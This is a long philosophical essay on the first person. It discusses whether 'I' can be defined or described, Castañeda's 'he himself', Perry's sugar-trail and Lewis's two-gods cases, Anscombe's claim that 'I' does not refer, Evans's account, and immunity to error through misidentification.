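These results show that the usual axioms, if consistent, do not rule out every real number being definable, though they do not prove that every real number is. The math-tea argument therefore cannot be a proof from those axioms. Hamkins and colleagues keep a weaker claim, that if a universe contains a map from its definable real numbers to their definitions, then it also contains real numbers that are not definable. Hamkins also proves that any countable model of set theory (one whose objects we could list from outside) sits inside a larger one in which everything is definable, so objects that are undefinable in the smaller model become definable in the larger one.

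Edith's compilers have to distinguish her from only finitely many other people, so they could not run out of formulas. Even with infinitely many people, a successful counting argument would show only that someone has no definition, not that Edith has none, let alone that everyone who says "I" has none.

### The stubborn agent

Didehvar doesn't count anything. On his account, an object is definable if some logical combination of statements of the form "X has property *p*" specifies it. Suppose somebody offers a property as a definition of me. His argument, which grew out of earlier work with Mohammad Saleh Zarepour on whether one can be certain of being a machine, runs roughly as follows:

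1. Some agent, real or merely possible, has the property and denies that I have it. This is the "stubborn agent".
2. The stubborn agent's claims are comparable with mine, so we need some way to judge between us.
3. No judgement would be fair. I would be the one who set the rules, and the stubborn agent would reject them or have no view about them.
4. So I can't be certain that I have the property. I am only as certain that I have it as that I don't.
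5. Any property that could define me, and that I could put into words, has a stubborn agent, because I could say that I don't have it. So no property defines "I" with certainty.

One of Didehvar's examples for step 1 is a machine whose output is that "I" is not a machine. By the ordinary rule for "I", this is a false statement about the machine itself, so it doesn't contradict Edith. To disagree with Edith, the machine would have to deny that Edith is a machine. We can grant Didehvar a machine that does, since possible agents can say anything and he doesn't require the denial to be true.

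Step 5 is harder to grant. If a definition succeeds, Edith is the only actual person who fits it, so the stubborn agent must be a merely possible person or Edith herself in a situation where she denies fitting it. Edith could deny fitting almost any description, but it doesn't follow that someone could fit the description while denying it. If the description includes "has never denied anything", anyone who denied fitting it would not fit it. Didehvar also counts an agent who is unable to agree, which may solve this problem. But that agent may just be unable to understand the question, which would give Edith no reason to doubt her answer.

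The move from a possible denial to uncertainty is the weakest part of the argument. If Edith and a careful colleague measure the same crack in a bridge and get different widths, Edith should measure it again, because her colleague's result is evidence that she made a mistake. The mere possibility that a colleague would get a different width gives her no such reason, since a colleague might also get the same one. If a possible denial were enough to remove certainty, nobody could be certain that 2 + 2 = 4, or of Didehvar's theorem, since some possible agent denies each of them.

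The lack of a neutral judge doesn't make the two sides equally credible either. An astronomer and a man who rejects telescopes may never agree on how to settle whether Jupiter has moons, but the astronomer still has better evidence. A defender could reply that certainty is a very high standard, and that Edith can't be certain even of her birth certificate number. Perhaps she can't, because registrars make mistakes, but that is a reason for caution about every record in the registry and has nothing to do with "I".

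Even if Edith were uncertain whether a description fitted her, it could still define her, just as the file singled her out while she lay in hospital not knowing whom it described. Didehvar's stated conclusion is only that no property can define "I" "in a certain way", by which he means with certainty. He then adds, without that qualification, that "I" is neither definable nor even describable.

Mathematics has clear cases of definition without knowledge. Tsirelson discusses a simplified version of a number named after Gregory Chaitin:

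Ω = *A*₁/2 + *A*₂/4 + *A*₃/8 + …

Here *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are each 1 or 0, depending on whether a certain complicated equation has a solution in whole numbers when we put 1, 2 and so on into it. A computer can search for solutions and raise its estimate of Ω, but no program can compute Ω as accurately as we like, because none can work out how long to search before it is safe to give up. The formula still defines Ω as one definite number.

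*A formula for any real number, maybe* (Hanson and Watson, 2026) gives a formula whose value the standard axioms of set theory leave almost completely open. The formula has exactly one value in each universe that satisfies the axioms, but depending on the universe, that value can be any reasonably simple non-negative real number. The formula would still be a definition even if a person didn't know which universe she was in, and so didn't know which number it picked out.

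### "I am I"

Didehvar sees that his argument proves too much. I am identical with myself, as everything is, but some agent could sincerely deny that I am I. By the same reasoning, I can't be certain that I am myself. He calls this a paradox and asks whether his theory has collapsed.

His repair separates two ways of knowing. By "outer sight" I know things as an observer does, and by "inner sight" I feel my own pain or feel that I am myself. He then rules out comparing a claim from inner sight with a claim from outer sight. So when I say "I am I" from inner sight and the stubborn agent denies it from outer sight, the denial does not undermine my certainty. He restates the original argument for outer properties only.

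The distinction has some merit, since Edith doesn't find out that her thumb hurts in the way her doctor does. But it doesn't explain why "I am I" is certain. The clerk in the registry has no inner sight of Edith Marlow, but he can be certain that she is Edith Marlow because everything is identical with itself. On the repaired theory, his claim comes from outer sight, so a stubborn agent could undermine it, and only Edith could be certain that Edith is Edith. The certainty of "2 + 2 = 4" would still be at risk. A better response would be to give up the principle that a possible denial removes certainty, but the rest of the argument depends on it.

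The repair also weakens the conclusion. If the argument applies only to outer properties, it leaves open whether something known by inner sight could define me.

### Defining Edith and defining "I"

Didehvar writes of defining "I", which could mean defining the person who says it or the word itself. Edith's certificate number already defines the person, unless the universe has two matching halves, each with an Edith who has that number.

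Defining "I" could mean finding a synonym for it. No third-person description can be a synonym, however well it fits Edith, because the clerk can use "the holder of certificate 4471902" to refer to Edith but cannot use "I" to refer to her.

"The person producing this utterance" does better, because it refers to the clerk when he says it and to Edith when she does. But it contains another indexical, "this". Hamkins and colleagues object to a similar shortcut in mathematics, saying it would be a kind of cheating to define π as "the value of the constant symbol π".

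A dictionary can still explain "I" by stating Kaplan's rule, which contains no indexical. The rule does not single out anybody, but a foreigner who learns it can use "I" correctly from then on.

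## Can someone know every description of herself and still not know who she is?

The word "I" has no third-person synonym, but we can't conclude from this fact about language whether there is anything a person can know only in the way she would express with "I". Castañeda approached that question in the 1960s by looking at how we report what other people know about themselves.

Suppose the Chair of a department says, "I am upset about the Dean's report," and a colleague wants to pass this on. *Quasi-Indexical Attitudes* (Kapitan, 1999) shows two ways she can get this wrong. If she repeats his words after "The Chair said that", she will seem to be the one who is upset. If she says "The Chair said that the Chair is upset", she leaves out that he was speaking of himself as himself. "The Chair said that he himself is upset" gets it right. Castañeda wrote this "he himself" as "he*". The colleague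 uses it to report that the Chair would have used an indexical, but it isn't an indexical when she says it, because its reference doesn't depend on who or where she is.

Castañeda held that no other expression can replace he*. Elkatip's *The validity of indexical arguments* (1996) quotes his conclusion that he* is "never replaceable by a name or a description", unless the replacement itself contains he*. We have seen why a description such as "the Editor of *Soul*" fails. Shigeta's *The Irreducibility of the Indexical 'I'* (2010) gives parallel cases for names and for "this". If a rich man called Gaskon has forgotten his name, he can know that he himself is rich without knowing that Gaskon is. He can also read that Gaskon is rich and still think that he himself is poor. "This man" fails too, because when a bystander says "Gaskon knows that this man is a millionaire", the bystander is doing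 the pointing, and Gaskon may not realise that he is the man in question.

Elkatip complains that Castañeda keeps mixing two subjects, the logic of sentences containing "he himself" and the psychology of self-knowledge. The complaint is partly fair, because a rule about which words we may swap in a report doesn't show that anyone lacks knowledge. To show that, Castañeda needed an example of someone who knows a great deal about himself and still doesn't know who he is.

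### The war hero's biographer

His example was a soldier called Quintus, who arrives unconscious at a military tent, wakes with amnesia, and over the following months becomes a war hero. Quintus then gets lost in combat and forgets the whole military chapter of his life. Later he grows fascinated by the hero, the only man ever to have suffered a hundred wounds in battle, and writes the most authoritative biography of him. According to Castañeda, Quintus now knows who the war hero was much better than most people do, but he doesn't know that he himself is the war hero. (Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, finds the order of events puzzling and suspects that Castañeda meant the heroism to come before the amnesia. The example works either way.)

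The logician Jaakko Hintikka thought that he could analyse "he himself" away. On his proposal, Quintus knows that he himself is the hero if

there is a person *x* such that *x* is Quintus, and Quintus knows that *x* is the hero.

Castañeda replied that the biographer already meets this condition. Hintikka answered that Castañeda had set too low a standard for knowing who someone is, and that Quintus would have to be able to say of a flesh-and-blood individual that he is the hero. Castañeda thought Quintus could do that too, because he had studied a real man's exploits.

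It is unclear what Hintikka's standard requires. If Quintus only has to point at the hero in person, he could do so by pointing at a mirror he mistook for a window, without realizing that he is the hero. If he must also know that he is pointing at himself, the analysis again relies on the idea of "himself".

Shigeta tries to settle the dispute by giving Quintus as much knowledge as logic allows. Cameras follow Quintus everywhere, and a daily paper, the *Quintus Times*, reports everything he does. He reads and remembers all of it. He also knows what he is doing while he does it, so we would expect him to notice that his days match those in the paper. Shigeta prevents this by supposing that Quintus's memories of his own actions turn false soon after he forms them. The story seems consistent, though it takes a very peculiar defect of memory to keep him ignorant. It also helps that the paper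 is a daily, because with a live broadcast he could raise an arm and see Quintus do the same.

Even so, Quintus knows some things about himself as himself. Perry retells the story with a soldier, Elwood Fritchey, who lies in a military hospital with a list of everyone in the recent battle and can't say which of them he is. When a nurse brings in a tray of food, Elwood says that he is hungry, and he knows whose mouth the food has to go into. Perry concludes that knowing who you are means knowing which person you are within some set of people you can identify. Elwood can pick himself out among the people in his room but not among the names on the list. Perry can find himself in the Palo Alto phone book but not on a list of Stanford's retired professors by university ID number. So Elwood lacks a link between the man in the bed and a name on the list.

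### Sugar on the floor

The best-known case, which involves no amnesia, comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a tall counter in a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Finally he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch. He had known from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he hadn't known what he would have expressed by saying "I am making a mess".

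A third-person truth would have shown Perry that he was making the mess only if he also believed that he was the person it described. Learning that John Perry was making a mess would have helped only if he believed that he was John Perry. If he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, learning that this philosopher was making a mess would have been enough, but only because he already believed "I am that philosopher". He might have been wrong about that. If he had shaved and gone to the A & P instead, and forgotten both, his belief about the bearded philosopher in Safeway would have been false, but "I am making a mess" would still have been true.

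A belief directly about Perry wouldn't have been enough either, just as it wasn't for the Editor who failed to recognise his own photograph. If Perry had seen his reflection in a mirror at the end of the counter and mistaken it for another man, he would have sped up to catch him.

Perry also imagines two lost campers who rely on the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. If we asked them to mark each sentence in the guidebook true or false, they might give identical answers, which would not reveal their disagreement.

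The shopper and the campers know only a few facts, but Perry's Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, has far more information. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Perry says that however much knowledge Lingens gathers, he won't know who or where he is until he is ready to say that this is aisle five on floor six, and that he is Rudolf Lingens.

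Reading could still help Lingens find out who he is. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, points out that Lingens can also look around. He knows that he himself has a particular view of the shelves. He may eventually conclude from his books that exactly one person in the world has that view, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five. He then knows who he is, because he has combined what he read with his knowledge that he himself has the view, which he didn't get from any book.

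### Two gods

Lewis then describes a harder case, in which two gods know exactly which possible world is theirs, and so know everything that is true of it. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and throws manna, and the other lives on top of the coldest mountain and throws thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Each knows that the god on the tallest mountain throws manna, but not whether he himself is that god.

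Lewis suggests that a god could fail to notice which god he is because each may have an equally perfect view of every part of the world, and so can't identify the place he is viewing it from. We should probably add that neither god can feel his arm moving when he throws. If he could, he would know what he was doing in the way Elwood knows he is hungry.

The gods differ from each other, unlike Black's spheres. The short description "the god on the tallest mountain" singles out one of them. That god knows that it singles somebody out, but he doesn't know that it is true of him.

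### The argument from ignorance

These stories support what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an argument from ignorance. Applied to either god, it runs:

1. He knows every truth that a third-person description could state.
2. There is something he doesn't know, namely which god he is.
3. So what he doesn't know is not a truth that a third-person description could state.

The conclusion follows from the premises, since he would already know any truth of that kind. The question is whether both premises could be true of anyone.

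Some critics think the argument only repeats Frege's puzzle about Hesperus and Phosphorus. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom the encyclopedia quotes, retell the supermarket story with a man who keeps passing Superman while looking for Clark Kent to tell him that Kent is making a mess. The man learns something when he discovers that they are the same person, but this gives us no reason to believe in a special kind of knowledge about Superman.

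But in that case we can write down what the man was missing. Anyone who reads and believes "Clark Kent is Superman" will know what he didn't, just as Hammurabi could have learned from "Hesperus is Phosphorus". The gods already know every sentence of that sort, so the god on the tallest mountain can't learn which god he is from another one. He already knows, for example, that the god on the tallest mountain is the god who throws manna. He could learn who he is from "You are the god on the tallest mountain", but that is not a third-person sentence.

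### Edith looks at her thumb

It is less clear that a human being could be in the gods' position. Edith, in her hospital bed with the file, may not stay there for long. Suppose that the file describes the shape of the sardine-tin scar and records that nobody else has one like it. She looks at her left thumb and reasons:

- The only person with a scar of that shape is Edith Marlow.
- I have a scar of that shape.
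- So I am Edith Marlow.

People nearly always have some description, however awkward, that they believe fits only them. According to the encyclopedia, a philosopher who wants the ignorance to last has to remove all such descriptions. If Lingens thinks he is the only bearded man in a plaid shirt who is reading a biography of Lingens, then a sentence saying where that man is will tell him where he is. He will stay ignorant only if he suspects that there is another such man somewhere. This is why the literature contains so many mirror-image universes and pairs of amnesiacs with identical experiences, and why Shigeta had to tamper with Quintus's memory. We may reasonably wonder how far to trust our judgements about people like these.

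Defenders of the argument reply that Edith's second line is already first-person knowledge, because she got the first line from the file but had to supply "I have a scar of that shape" herself. According to the encyclopedia, this reply has some merit, but the defenders set out to offer a clear example and now simply insist on their theory.

They can do better than insist, however. Let the nurse read the same file. She believes every line of it, as Edith does, but she would be wrong to conclude "I am Edith Marlow". The lines are true whoever reads them, and the conclusion is true only when Edith draws it. The lines therefore can't guarantee the conclusion, and Edith must have added something that is true in her case and not in the nurse's. (A file can support some conclusions about "I". If it records that everyone is mortal, any reader may conclude that she is mortal, because that is true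 of all of them.)

This reasoning involves no gods or strange amnesiacs, and it applies to a file of any length. It shows that the file is never enough by itself. That is less than the story of the gods was meant to show, because it leaves open whether Edith could read the whole file, look at her thumb and still not know who she was.

Lasting ignorance of the time is much more ordinary than lasting ignorance of who one is. Lewis describes an insomniac who lies awake for hours, wondering what time it is. He knows that he spends the night of 13–14 February 1978 doing this. But his state of mind at 3.49 a.m. is much the same as it was an hour earlier and will be an hour later, so he has nothing to match against a record of the night, and even with a complete record he could not work out how much of the night was left.

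### "The thinker of this thought"

Perhaps "the thinker of this thought" is one description that each of us can apply to herself without any help. Even a god with an equally perfect view of everything could hardly doubt that it fitted him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* considers a similar proposal, "the subject of these conscious states", and notes that it contains a demonstrative, "these". A demonstrative was also the obstacle when we tried to define "I" as "the person producing this utterance".

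We could try to take "this" out by naming the thoughts. Suppose that both gods are wondering which god they are. Call the wondering above the tallest mountain *T*₁, and the wondering above the coldest *T*₂. The gods know about every thought that either of them has, so each knows that the thinker of *T*₁ throws manna. But neither knows which god he is, because he doesn't know whether this thought, the one he is having, is *T*₁ or *T*₂. So he doesn't know whether "the thinker of *T*₁" describes him. He does know that "the thinker of this thought" describes him, but that isn't a third-person description.

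The proposal might still be useful if it let us explain "I" by means of "this". P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans argued that the explanation has to go the other way, because we can refer to our own experiences only if we can already refer to ourselves. On such a view, to think of a headache as this headache is to think of it as mine. Kapitan similarly argues that a speaker can't look for whoever produced the word "I" to decide whom she means by it, since she would have to produce it first. Strawson and Evans may be wrong, since a baby can presumably attend to a pain without thinking of it as hers. But even if they are, the description still contains "this".

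### Is the god unsure which world is real?

Robert Stalnaker denies that Lewis's gods are possible. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* describes his view that anyone who doesn't know who she is must also be unsure which possible world is actual. If he is right, nobody could know everything about her world without knowing who she is.

We can see how this works for Lingens with just two possible worlds. In the actual world, @, Lingens is the man lost in the library, and he is hungry. In the other world, *w*, the lost and hungry man is John Perry, while Lingens is somewhere else and has recently eaten. Write ⟨Lingens, @⟩ for being Lingens in @, and ⟨Perry, *w*⟩ for being Perry in *w*. Each pair is a centered world, a possible world with an individual marked in it. (We can leave times out.) For all Lingens knows, he could be in either position:

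| Position | Is he himself hungry? | Is Lingens hungry? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨Lingens, @⟩ | yes | yes |
| ⟨Perry, *w*⟩ | yes | no |

He is hungry in both, so he knows that he himself is hungry. But he doesn't know that Lingens is hungry, because that is false in *w*. When he finds out who he is, he rules out *w*, and so he also learns a truth about the world that anybody could have known.

Stalnaker's general rule is that a person's knowledge can never leave open two positions in the same world. Lewis's god breaks this rule because his knowledge leaves open whether he is the god on the tallest mountain or the god on the coldest mountain in his world, *W*.

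The paper says it is plausible that the gods are impossible, but it also points out that if knowledge reports are added to these models in the simplest way, the principle that people know only truths seems to fail. If Perry starts from "Lingens knows that he himself is hungry" and detaches the last part, he ends up falsely saying "I am hungry". This shouldn't worry Stalnaker much, because Castañeda had already ruled out detaching "he himself" from such a report.

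The models also allow Lingens not to know something without knowing that Lingens doesn't know it. The paper counts this against them too, but it seems right for an amnesiac. For all he knows, Lingens is at home and knows that he has eaten.

Applying Stalnaker's rule to the gods raises a more serious problem. The worlds @ and *w* differ in ordinary facts, such as who has eaten, but the gods know all the ordinary facts. If a god is unsure which world is actual, the alternative must match *W* in every quality and differ only in which god is where. We can call the gods Aldo and Bruno, with Aldo on the tallest mountain in *W*. In the alternative, *V*, they have traded places, and Bruno throws the manna.

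Believers in non-qualitative haecceities can accept that *V* is a different possibility from *W*. A qualitativist will probably say that *V* is just *W* described again. She can still keep Stalnaker's rule, but then she must hold that a god who knew every quality of his world would thereby know which god he was, and it is hard to see why he would.

Lewis himself considered the appeal to *V* and argued that it fails even if *V* is a real possibility. If the god knows that his world is *W*, he knows that Aldo lives on the tallest mountain and Bruno on the coldest. But he still doesn't know which of the two mountains he lives on. He can still wonder whether he threw manna, and now also whether he is Aldo.

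If he is Aldo, his sentence "I am on the tallest mountain" would express the truth that Aldo is on the tallest mountain. He knows that truth, but he doesn't know that his sentence would express it. If he were Bruno, the same words would express something he knows to be false.

A defender of Stalnaker could answer that nobody can really tell *W* from *V* without knowing which god he is. That would save the rule, but then the god couldn't learn that his world was *W* just by reading "Aldo lives on the tallest mountain". He would first need to know whether he was Aldo. So even if Lewis's gods are impossible, nobody can learn who she is from third-person truths alone. She must already know something about herself as herself, if only that she has a scar on her thumb.

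It doesn't follow that the world contains a fact missing from the file. Lewis compares a map that leaves out the railways with one that leaves out the dot marking the map's own location. The first misrepresents the countryside, while the second is accurate but doesn't show a walker where she is. Lewis thought third-person knowledge was incomplete only in the way the second map is. The story of the gods doesn't prove him right, because someone who thinks each god is ignorant of a further fact, namely which god he is, could tell the same story.

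## How does "I" pick out the right person without a description?

In hospital, Edith could look at her thumb and think "I have a scar of that shape" before she knew her own name. Nothing in the file told her who "I" referred to. Kaplan's rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it may explain how she could do this. On this rule, anyone who uses "I" refers to herself, however little she knows.

### Notes and recordings

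Suppose Edith records a message for her office telephone that says, "I'm not here now." When someone calls while she is out, the message is true, even though the rules for "I", "here" and "now" seem to imply that nobody can say this truly. "I" still refers to Edith. The problem comes from "now", which the caller takes to mean the time of the call rather than the time of the recording.

Notes are a harder case for the rule that "I" refers to whoever produces it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are off sick and a colleague leaves a note on your door that reads "I am not here now". Your colleague produced the "I", but it seems to refer to you. Stefano Predelli has proposed that the writer's intention settles the reference, while Eros Corazza and two co-authors appeal to convention. If your colleague stuck the note on the wrong door, "I" would presumably still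 refer to you on Predelli's view, but by the usual convention for such notes it would refer to whoever has that office.

These cases don't much weaken the rule for thoughts, because a thought, unlike written words, can't be left on someone else's door. A different case is a more serious problem. Suppose Edith, still without her memory, rings the office number from hospital and doesn't recognise the voice on the recording. She thinks, "Whoever said that 'I' sounds tired." She has referred to the producer of the word, and she is the producer, but she has not thought of herself as herself. So a person can apply the rule correctly to a particular "I" and still lack the kind of thought the rule was meant to explain.

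### The people who call themselves "A"

Anscombe (1975), in *The First Person*, uses a similar gap to object to explaining "I" as the word each person uses to speak of himself. In a case much like that of the Editor of *Soul*, John Smith speaks knowingly and intentionally of a man named in a will, without realising that he is that man. He is speaking of himself in the ordinary sense, so to rule this case out, the explanation needs Castañeda's "he himself". According to Anscombe, we can explain "he himself" only by means of "I", so the explanation would be circular.

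She also imagines a society in which everyone has two names. One is a letter from "B" to "Z", printed on the chest and back, where the wearer can't see it. The other is "A", printed on the inside of everyone's wrist. People use the chest letters to report what others do and "A" to report what they do themselves, which they learn by observation, inference and testimony. If B sees a hand with "A" on its wrist pick up a cup, he says "A picked up a cup". We check his report by finding out whether B picked up a cup, and he will sometimes be wrong because the wrist was someone else's.

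What a person says using "A", as with "I", is true if and only if it is true of that person. Yet the people in the story may have no self-consciousness. Each keeps track of one particular body, much as he might keep track of a neighbour's. Anscombe remarks that machines with scanners could do this just as well.

She compares them with a man called Baldy, who fell out of a carriage in a letter that William James published. When the carriage stopped, he asked who had fallen out. Told that Baldy had, he said, "Did Baldy fall out? Poor Baldy!" He knew that somebody had fallen and was trying to work out who. His companions could tell that something was wrong, so the difference between using "I" and using "A" is not just a private feeling.

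Noonan, in *The First Person and "The First Person"*, thinks that we can state the rule without circularity by leaving out "himself": for any person *x*, when *x* uses "I", *x* refers to *x*. Noonan also varies the story so that understanding "A" requires only using it for the person one observes in the special, limited way that people usually observe themselves. If somebody then tampered with B's senses so that B observed C in this way, B would be right to call C "A". So a word that depends on observation refers to its user only as long as the user's senses are connected in the usual way.

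Anscombe's story still shows that the rule tells a listener whom "I" refers to, but not what it takes to think of oneself as oneself. Some defenders of the rule reply that we should never have expected it to explain that. Kaplan, however, claimed that the special way in which each of us is presented to himself is simply "under the character of 'I'". Anscombe's "A"-users are a good reason to doubt this. *Questions of reference and the reflexivity of first-person thought* (2022) defends a compromise, on which the rule explains why first-person thoughts are special only if thinkers are acquainted with what their own thoughts are like.

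### Does "I" refer to anything?

Anscombe's own conclusion was much more radical. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If "I" refers, it works like a name, a description or the word "this". Each of these needs some conception of the object, by which the speaker reaches it.
2. "This" can fail to refer. Someone may carry in a box and say "This is all that is left of poor Jones", meaning the ashes, without knowing that the box is empty.
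3. "I" can't fail in that way. Nor can anyone who uses it pick the wrong person. A bishop may take a lady's knee for his own, but can he take the lady for himself?
4. So the object must be present whenever someone thinks "I". But suppose Anscombe floats in a tank of tepid water, numb all over and unable to see, speak or touch herself. Her body is not present to her senses, and she can still think, "I won't let this happen again!"
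5. Only the thinking itself is left, which is what Descartes took himself to be. But then what makes the thinker of one "I"-thought the same as the thinker of the next? Why suppose there is only one thinker, and not ten thinking in unison?
6. These questions have no sensible answer, so "I" does not refer.

Anscombe points out that nobody looks for what "it" refers to in "It is raining", and that the Latin *ambulo*, "I walk", has no separate word for the subject. On her view, "I am sitting" is true if this human being here is sitting, but "I" is not a name for that human being, and "I am Elizabeth Anscombe" is not a statement of identity.

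Most readers have found this incredible. Botterell and Stainton, in *An Anscombean Reference for 'I'?*, think the objections are too obvious for Anscombe to have meant it, though Haddock (2019), in *I am NN*, tries to reconstruct her argument so that we can see its conclusion as true. One objection is that Edith can reason "I am Edith Marlow, and Edith Marlow inspects bridges, so I inspect bridges". Garret (1994), in *Anscombe and the First Person*, explains that on the common-sense view, "I am F", said by X, is true if and only if "X is F" is true, because "I" and "X" refer to the same person. Anscombe accepts the pattern but has to explain it another way.

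The first step is the weakest because, as Noonan notes, Anscombe's list leaves out "here" and "now". "This" needs something to fasten on to, but the heiress in the trunk could think "It is quiet here" with no idea where she was. If "I" belongs with "here", the tank shows only that "I" doesn't work like "this", not that it fails to refer.

Howell (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, tries to keep a description instead. Even an amnesiac in a tank, he says, has some information about herself, because she knows what is going on in her mind. But "the person who is wondering where in the world she is" may not single her out. If a hundred amnesiacs wake up in a hundred tanks, several of them will probably be wondering that. Howell therefore proposes "that which is having this sensation", where "this" picks out one particular sensation through attention.

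Naming the sensation causes the same trouble as naming the gods' wonderings did. If you stamp on my foot and call the sensation "Bobby", I may not realise that I am "the person having Bobby". Howell replies that I must also think of the sensation by attending to it as I have it. This seems right, but it means that the description isn't enough by itself.

### Evans's alternative

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans modelled "I" on "here". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought* explains his account with an example in which I see a weasel nearby and am disposed to think "There is a weasel here". Information from my surroundings feeds straight into my "here"-thoughts, and those thoughts influence what I do. I don't first pick out a place as the one with a weasel and then work out that the place is here.

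First-person thoughts draw on particular ways of getting information about oneself. If Edith has a headache, introspection disposes her to think "I have a headache". She can tell through bodily awareness that her legs are crossed, by sight that she is in front of a bridge, and from memory that she had toast for breakfast. Evans calls such thoughts identification-free because they don't rest on a pair of beliefs such as "that woman has a headache" and "I am that woman".

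This lets Evans answer the tank case. While Anscombe floats in the tank, the channels carry no information from her body, but her thoughts would still respond if any came through, just as a telephone line still connects two houses when nobody is speaking. Evans adds that the channels are not enough for her to think of herself as herself, and that she must also understand that she is one object among many in an objective world.

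So Edith's "I"-thoughts can be about her because of how she is connected to herself, whether or not she has a description of herself. But this also means that "I" can sometimes fail to refer. Evans says that if a person's introspective information came from one human being and her bodily sensations from another, her "I" would not pick out a unique object, even though she would seem to herself to be thinking about herself.

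That contradicts Anscombe's third step, which Noonan thinks we should give up. In one of his examples, a well-known story, surgeons transplant the two halves of one brain into two bodies. According to Lewis, two people, whom Noonan calls Lefty and Righty, shared a single body before the operation. When they said "I am hungry" with their one mouth, neither could mean only himself. Other philosophers say there was one person before the operation, who then ceased to exist. Noonan claims only that nothing shows Lewis's description to be wrong. But for someone in Edith's position, the case is so remote that the rule is as reliable as anything in language.

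### Whose arm is broken?

If a thought doesn't rest on an identification, the thinker can't have got the identification wrong. Wittgenstein illustrated this with a tangle of bodies, in which I see somebody else's broken arm, mistake it for mine and judge "I have a broken arm". But if I judge "I am in pain" because I feel a pain, it makes no sense to wonder whether the person in pain is me.

Sydney Shoemaker turned the contrast into a definition. An error of misidentification occurs when someone knows that *a* is F and judges that *b* is F because she mistakenly believes that *a* is *b*. With the arm, the reasoning would be:

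- The owner of that arm has a broken arm. (True)
- I am the owner of that arm. (False)
- So I have a broken arm.

When I judge "I am in pain" from feeling the pain, I don't need a separate step that identifies the person in pain as me. Philosophers call this judgment immune to error through misidentification.

A judgement can be immune to misidentification and still be false. If I mistake a sensation of cold for a pain, "I am in pain" is false, but not because I have confused myself with somebody else. Immunity also depends on how a person reaches the judgement. If Edith read "in pain" on the wrong patient's chart, she could misidentify herself as easily as with the arm. She could also be wrong about whose thumb is scarred, because she found the scar by looking, and in a crowded ambulance she might have been looking at another passenger's hand.

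Philosophers dispute how many judgements are immune. According to *Self-Identification and Self-Reference*, Evans extended immunity from mental states to bodily ones, which Shoemaker had not done. If wires ran from the nurse's nerves to Edith's brain, Edith might feel a pain when the nurse pricked her own thumb, and the pain would still be Edith's. But if the nurse crossed her legs and Edith felt as though her own were crossed, Edith's judgement "My legs are crossed" could be false even though somebody's legs were crossed. A defender of Evans could reply that only judgements based on normal bodily awareness are immune, and that Edith no longer has it. That may be right, but judgements about pain are immune without this restriction.

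Memory can produce a subtler error. Suppose Edith seems to remember watching a bridge collapse, and a doctor tells her that some of her memories came from another person's brain. She has to give up "I saw the bridge collapse", but she can keep "Somebody saw the bridge collapse". James Pryor called this error which-misidentification, where a person has grounds for thinking something is F but is wrong about which thing it is. It differs from Shoemaker's kind of error because Edith hasn't confused herself with any particular person she knew about. The judgement "I am F" is immune to which-misidentification only if losing the grounds for it would also mean losing the grounds for "Somebody is F".

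### Thoughts that patients say are not theirs

Some people with schizophrenia report that thoughts in their minds belong to someone else, a symptom psychiatrists call thought insertion. In 1970 the psychiatrist C. S. Mellor described a woman who said that the thoughts of the television presenter Eamonn Andrews came into her mind as she looked out at her garden. She said he treated her mind like a screen and flashed his thoughts on to it.

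John Campbell and other philosophers have asked whether this is an error of identification about a present thought. Shoemaker's definition doesn't cover it, because the woman takes her own thought for Andrews's, not the other way around. But it does look like which-misidentification, since she is right that somebody is thinking the thought and wrong about who. If introspection can leave open who is thinking a thought, then "I am thinking this" is less secure than "I am in pain" seemed to be.

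The usual reply distinguishes having a thought from producing it. The woman complains that the thoughts come into her mind, so she doesn't doubt whose mind it is. She denies that she is thinking them up. Similarly, if a doctor stimulated a nerve and Edith's arm rose, Edith could say "I didn't do that" without doubting whose arm it was. On this reply, "This thought is occurring to me" is immune, but "I produced this thought" is not.

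This fits what the patients say and preserves the central examples of immunity, but it leaves the immune claim with rather little content. A person who can't be wrong that a thought is occurring to her might still be wrong that she is its author, and "I am thinking" ordinarily suggests both.

### Why Descartes' argument fails

Wittgenstein suspected that immunity to misidentification makes people believe in souls. When I say that I am in pain, I don't pick out anything and ascribe the pain to it. People may notice only that I haven't picked out a body, and conclude that I must have picked out something that isn't a body.

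Descartes reaches a similar conclusion more carefully in the *Meditations*. He could doubt that he had a body but not that he existed, so he inferred that he was not a body. The standard objection is that doubt depends on how a person thinks of a thing, as it did for Hammurabi with Hesperus and Phosphorus. Anscombe adds that Descartes' argument would equally show that he was not Descartes, since he could also doubt the existence of a certain Frenchman christened René. She thinks he would have accepted this.

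Ismael (2010), in *Me, Again*, traces the argument's continuing appeal to an odd feature of "I". Yesterday's "today is wet" is no reason to take an umbrella now, so to carry information from one "today" to another, I need to know when one day ends and the next begins. But if Edith thought "I am cold" a moment ago and now thinks "I am hungry", she can conclude that someone was cold and then hungry without checking that the two thoughts concern the same person, or knowing what makes them thoughts of one person.

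Ismael explains how this could work by imagining trees that sense the weather. Each opens its leaves in rain and closes them in sun, and hears about weather elsewhere only from birds. Because a tree never moves, its "here" always refers to the same place. It can therefore attach "here" to all the weather it senses directly and combine these reports freely, as long as it keeps them separate from what the birds tell it. The tree doesn't need to know what a place is, let alone which place it is in.

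Ismael suggests that we use "I" in a similar way. Each of us attaches it to whatever thoughts and experiences we have and combines the results without restriction. This works because other people's thoughts reach us only through what they say and do, while our own affect one another directly. These direct connections take the place of a description or a concept of the self. If Ismael is right, this also answers Anscombe's question about how different "I"-thoughts could have the same thinker, since a person can keep referring to one lasting thing without being able to say what makes it the same thing.

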